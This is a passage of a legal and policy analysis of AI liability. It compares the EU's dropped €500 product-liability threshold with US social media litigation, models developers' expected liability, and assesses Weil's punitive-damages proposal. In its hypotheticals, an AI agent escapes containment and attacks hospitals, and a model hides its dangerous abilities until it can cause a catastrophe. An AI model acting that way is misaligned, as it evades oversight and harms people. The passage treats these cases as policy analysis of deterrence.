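The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) concluded that the threshold had shifted lawsuits to national law without reducing their total number. That conclusion may be too strong, because the Commission inferred it from manufacturers' argument that consumers had other remedies and gave no count of the small claims brought under national law. Some consumers presumably gave up when they learned that they would have to prove carelessness.

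Few people sued under the directive. An earlier evaluation found 798 court cases between 2000 and 2016. The Commission thought this was too low and estimated 209 to 452 court cases a year, plus 1,255 to 3,165 claims settled out of court. Even the highest estimate of court cases is about one a year for every million people. That estimate covers all kinds of products and includes claims for death and injury, for which the directive never set a minimum.

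Manufacturers and insurers had warned that relaxing the threshold or the rules of proof would bring more claims for minor damage, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018). The impact assessment estimated the effects of several possible changes:

| Change | Estimated increase in claims |
|---|---|
| Drop the €500 threshold and allow more time to claim for injuries that develop slowly | 2% |
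| Make defects easier to prove in complex products | 5% |
| Make manufacturers prove that their products were not defective | 10% |
| Cover discrimination and breaches of privacy | 16% for makers of connected devices and AI systems |

These figures are assumptions based on interviews and expert opinion, and they apply to different groups of companies. But they suggest that the minimum size of harm a law covers affects litigation less than the rules of proof or the kinds of harm covered. The Commission also found that 53% of rejected claims failed because the claimant could not prove the case.

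The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) gives the €500 threshold as an example of rules that "excessively limited" people's ability to claim. The impact assessment adds that the threshold treated people unequally. Consumer prices were almost three times as high in the most expensive member state as in the cheapest, so the same broken appliance might qualify in one country and not in another. Some countries also subtracted €500 from every award, so an owner who lost €800 would receive only €300 there, compared with €800 in most countries.

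The Commission expected that the additional small claims would be settled and that class actions over property would remain very rare. The German think tank cep accepted in its brief *Product Liability* that dropping the threshold would help people make small claims, but warned that it might increase litigation.

The European Parliament and Council's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) dropped the threshold. It also makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, and it covers medically recognised psychological injury. It is less clear whether the directive covers a wrong answer about ibuprofen, because it excludes information from its definition of a product.

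The new directive still limits litigation by excluding some kinds of harm. Purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create liability by themselves. People also cannot claim for the loss of data they use for work, an exclusion that lawmakers expressly justified by the risk of excessive litigation. The AI LEAD Act has no such exclusions, so American legislators can learn more from Europe's experience about covering small physical injuries than about covering every financial or emotional loss.

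According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It will therefore be years before anyone can check the Commission's estimates against actual claims.

### Social media lawsuits in the United States

American lawsuits over social media are far more numerous, and plaintiffs brought them under existing law. In October 2022, a federal panel assigned more than two dozen suits against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube to one judge in California. Law Street Media's *Social Media Product Liability Suits Against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube* describes them as product liability cases about harm to young users. By October 2025 there were more than 2,000 suits, according to Calvert's *Federal Multidistrict Litigation and Social Media Addiction* (2025).

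The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation counted 2,243 pending in January 2026. Its *Pending MDL Dockets By Actions Pending August 3 2026* (2026) lists 3,137, an increase of 40% in seven months. A separate proceeding in California's state courts includes over 3,000 more, according to Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*

Social media companies faced a wave of suits even though Congress had not created a special duty of care for them. An AI statute that covers only catastrophes and leaves other law in place would not prevent a similar wave, and the roughly 80 suits against OpenAI could grow in number the same way. A narrow duty reduces litigation only if the statute also removes claims that people can already bring.

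Europeans can also sue over a single injury, so the lack of a harm threshold cannot explain why Americans have filed thousands of suits over social media. The comparison is rough, because the American figures count pending suits and some Europeans sue under national law. American rules encourage people to sue, since claimants who lose usually do not have to pay the other side's lawyers, and juries can award large sums. The European Commission, by contrast, assumed that Europeans who lose bear the legal costs.

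A few thousand suits is also not unusual for a product that millions of Americans use. In August, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation listed 4,156 suits over the Paragard contraceptive device and 3,928 over a group of drugs that includes Ozempic.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how much defendants pay. Bansal reports that the first jury to reach a verdict ordered Meta and Google to pay one young woman $6 million, which Meta is appealing. In a single case brought by New Mexico, a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, according to CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026). Bansal puts Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general at up to $17.1 billion, slightly below Levy's figure of $18 billion. Allowing only attorneys general to sue AI developers would greatly reduce the number of lawsuits,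 but not necessarily the amount developers pay.

The settlements in social media cases are better evidence against a broad duty than the number of suits. Judges chose several of these cases as tests, so that both sides could learn how juries valued the claims, but companies have settled most of them before a verdict. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but are settling "even cases they might win" to avoid a massive verdict. In August, an appeals court also rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 barred the federal suits (Mion 2026, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*). AI developers under a broad duty might similarly pay for injuries that their models did not cause.

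Legislators can deal with weak claims more directly than by setting a threshold. They could require a medical diagnosis for psychological injury, as the new European directive does, or limit the right to sue to injured people and their families. Reuters' *What's the latest in the trials* (2026) notes that school districts are among those suing social media companies, although a district's own losses are mainly financial. A threshold of 50 deaths would exclude such claims, but also the claim of a family with clear proof that a company's carelessness killed their child.

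### How a company's assets limit deterrence

Lawsuits can also make developers more careful, but only up to the amount they can pay, as Gabriel Weil points out in an essay for Noema. The same limit applies to the ARCH Act's strict liability. A company's assets act as a cap on liability even if no statute sets one, and *Catastrophic Liability* notes that a cap on liability does not limit the actual harm.

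Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its models cause many small injuries that cost a total of $200 million each year. Each year, the models also create a 10% chance of a $300 million event, a 1% chance of a $2 billion event and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

The table shows how much of the expected harm the developer would pay for on average if it were liable for all the harm a rule covers. The first two liability columns assume that victims successfully claim for every covered harm. The last column assumes instead that victims of small injuries recover only a tenth of their losses.

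| Yearly risk | Expected harm | Liability only above $1 billion | Liability for everything | Liability for everything, but a tenth of small losses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small injuries | $200 million | $0 | $200 million | $20 million |
| 10% chance of $300 million | $30 million | $0 | $30 million | $30 million |
| 1% chance of $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
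| 0.1% chance of $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total | $1.25 billion | $120 million (9.6%) | $350 million (28%) | $170 million (13.6%) |

Under both rules, the developer's expected cost is less than the expected harm, mainly because the developer can pay only $100 billion of the $1 trillion catastrophe. At a 0.1% chance, the catastrophe adds $1 billion to the expected harm but only $100 million to the developer's expected cost. The narrow rule also leaves out $230 million of expected harm from small injuries and the $300 million event.

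The effect on precautions depends on which harms a safeguard prevents. Suppose a filter costs $40 million a year and prevents half of the small injuries, or $100 million of harm. Under the narrow rule, the developer has no financial reason to install it. Under the broad rule, the filter saves the developer $100 million in liability, so it is worth installing. But if victims recover only a tenth of their losses, it saves just $10 million and the developer leaves it out, so too few successful claims can be as much of a problem as too many lawsuits.

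A different safeguard costs $150 million a year and halves the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe. It prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the developer only $50 million under either rule, so adding liability for small harms gives the developer no more reason to adopt it.

Liability for small harms can help prevent a catastrophe if one safeguard reduces several risks. Better monitoring that cost $80 million a year and halved all four risks would save the developer $60 million under the narrow rule and $175 million under the broad one. The monitoring would be worth buying only under the broad rule, and buying it would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

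Developers have reasons besides liability to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster, including the safety of their own staff. A law can also let an official act before harm occurs, as SB 1047 would have done. An order that stops a dangerous release works equally well whether or not the company could pay for the damage. A narrow duty enforced this way could therefore do more about the largest risks than a broad duty that people can enforce only after an injury.

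### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. In the example above, the $1 trillion catastrophe accounts for 80% of the expected harm. He proposes that courts "pull forward" this missing liability by awarding punitive damages (money on top of compensation) in smaller cases.

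Suppose the $300 million event is an AI agent escaping and attacking several hospitals, and the same failure could have led to the $1 trillion catastrophe. Because the event has a 10% chance of happening each year, a court would have to add $9 billion to the $300 million in compensation to make the developer bear the missing $900 million a year. The developer could afford that. Its total expected cost under the broad rule would then rise from $350 million to $1.25 billion, which equals the expected harm.

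This gives people who worry only about catastrophes a good reason to support liability for smaller harms. If the duty covered only harms of at least $1 billion, the hospitals would have no claim under it, and no court could use their lawsuit to make the developer pay for the larger risk. Large awards would also help victims like Hugging Face that lack the resources to sue, because lawyers would be more willing to take their cases for a share of the damages, although this would mean more lawsuits.

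The proposal would require major changes to American law. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but many dangerous mistakes are only careless. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and $9 billion in punitive damages would be 30 times the $300 million in compensation. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court also considered the harm that the defendant's conduct might have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case, which would include most potential victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

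Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that had not happened. If the true yearly chance of one were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the right award in the hospital case would fall from $9 billion to $900 million. Experts can easily disagree by a factor of ten about such an event, and a jury would have no past catastrophes to check the experts' estimates against.

Weil's approach also depends on smaller events happening first. That is likely in the example, because a $300 million event is 100 times as probable as the catastrophe. But a model that hid its dangerous abilities until it could cause enormous damage might not cause a smaller event first, and then there would be no case in which to award punitive damages.

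Weil planned to use a February 2026 talk to propose combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, according to Harvard College (2026). Developers of models with more dangerous capabilities would need more insurance, so they would pay for some of the risk in advance, as under Trout's plan. If the developer in the example bought $100 billion of insurance at a price that accurately reflected the risk, its expected cost for the catastrophe would double to $200 million. But $100 billion is about six times the coverage that the American nuclear scheme provides.

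### Do precautions against everyday harm reduce catastrophic risk?

Many safeguards against everyday harm would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A database of drug interactions might have protected the woman who took ibuprofen, but it would not stop anyone from building a nerve agent. Nor would a filter that detects suicidal users keep an AI agent inside its test environment. Monitoring AI agents for unauthorised access is more likely to help prevent both small and large harms, because an agent that can break into one company may be able to break into a power grid.

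A broad duty could draw attention away from catastrophes. In the example, the $1 trillion catastrophe accounts for 80% of the expected harm. It makes up about 83% of the developer's expected liability under the narrow rule, but only 29% under the broad rule. A company that assigned safety staff in proportion to its legal costs would therefore move most of them to smaller problems under the broad rule.

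A broad duty could draw safety experts away from preventing catastrophes if those experts are scarce. If the developer can hire more people, the duty gives it a reason to do so, and catastrophe work remains just as worthwhile because the developer's expected liability for the catastrophe is still $100 million. But a company cannot quickly replace a biological weapons expert whom it has moved to chatbot complaints. A legislature could reduce this risk by combining a broad duty with specific requirements for testing and containing dangerous models.

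Punitive damages could also lead a developer to prevent only the smaller harm that triggers them. In the hospital example, the developer would face a 10% chance each year of paying $9.3 billion, so preventing the attack would be worth up to $930 million a year. It could spend $20 million on a filter that stopped its agents from contacting hospitals but not from escaping. The filter would prevent the hospital attack, which could have warned everyone else, but the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe would stay the same.

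Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), calling it a "Goodhart problem" after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve it for its own sake. He proposes allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. For example, a company that failed to contain its agents could face large punitive damages after a small break-in, while one whose chatbot gave bad advice about ibuprofen would normally pay only compensation.

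That rule would give developers a reason to fix the underlying failure, but a court would have to decide which precautions reduce both risks, and even the developer's own engineers might disagree about that. Companies could also produce paperwork that looks good in court without making their models safer, which AI Frontiers calls "accountability theatre". A narrow duty carries the same danger if judges or officials examine a developer's documents without checking its tests.

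Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core policy problem directly. An advantage of his approach is that officials do not have to specify every precaution in advance. But in the numerical example, ordinary liability covers at most 28% of the expected harm. To cover the rest through lawsuits, courts would have to award enormous sums for disasters that had not happened. But a regulator could require better containment after the first small break-in, even if nobody sued.
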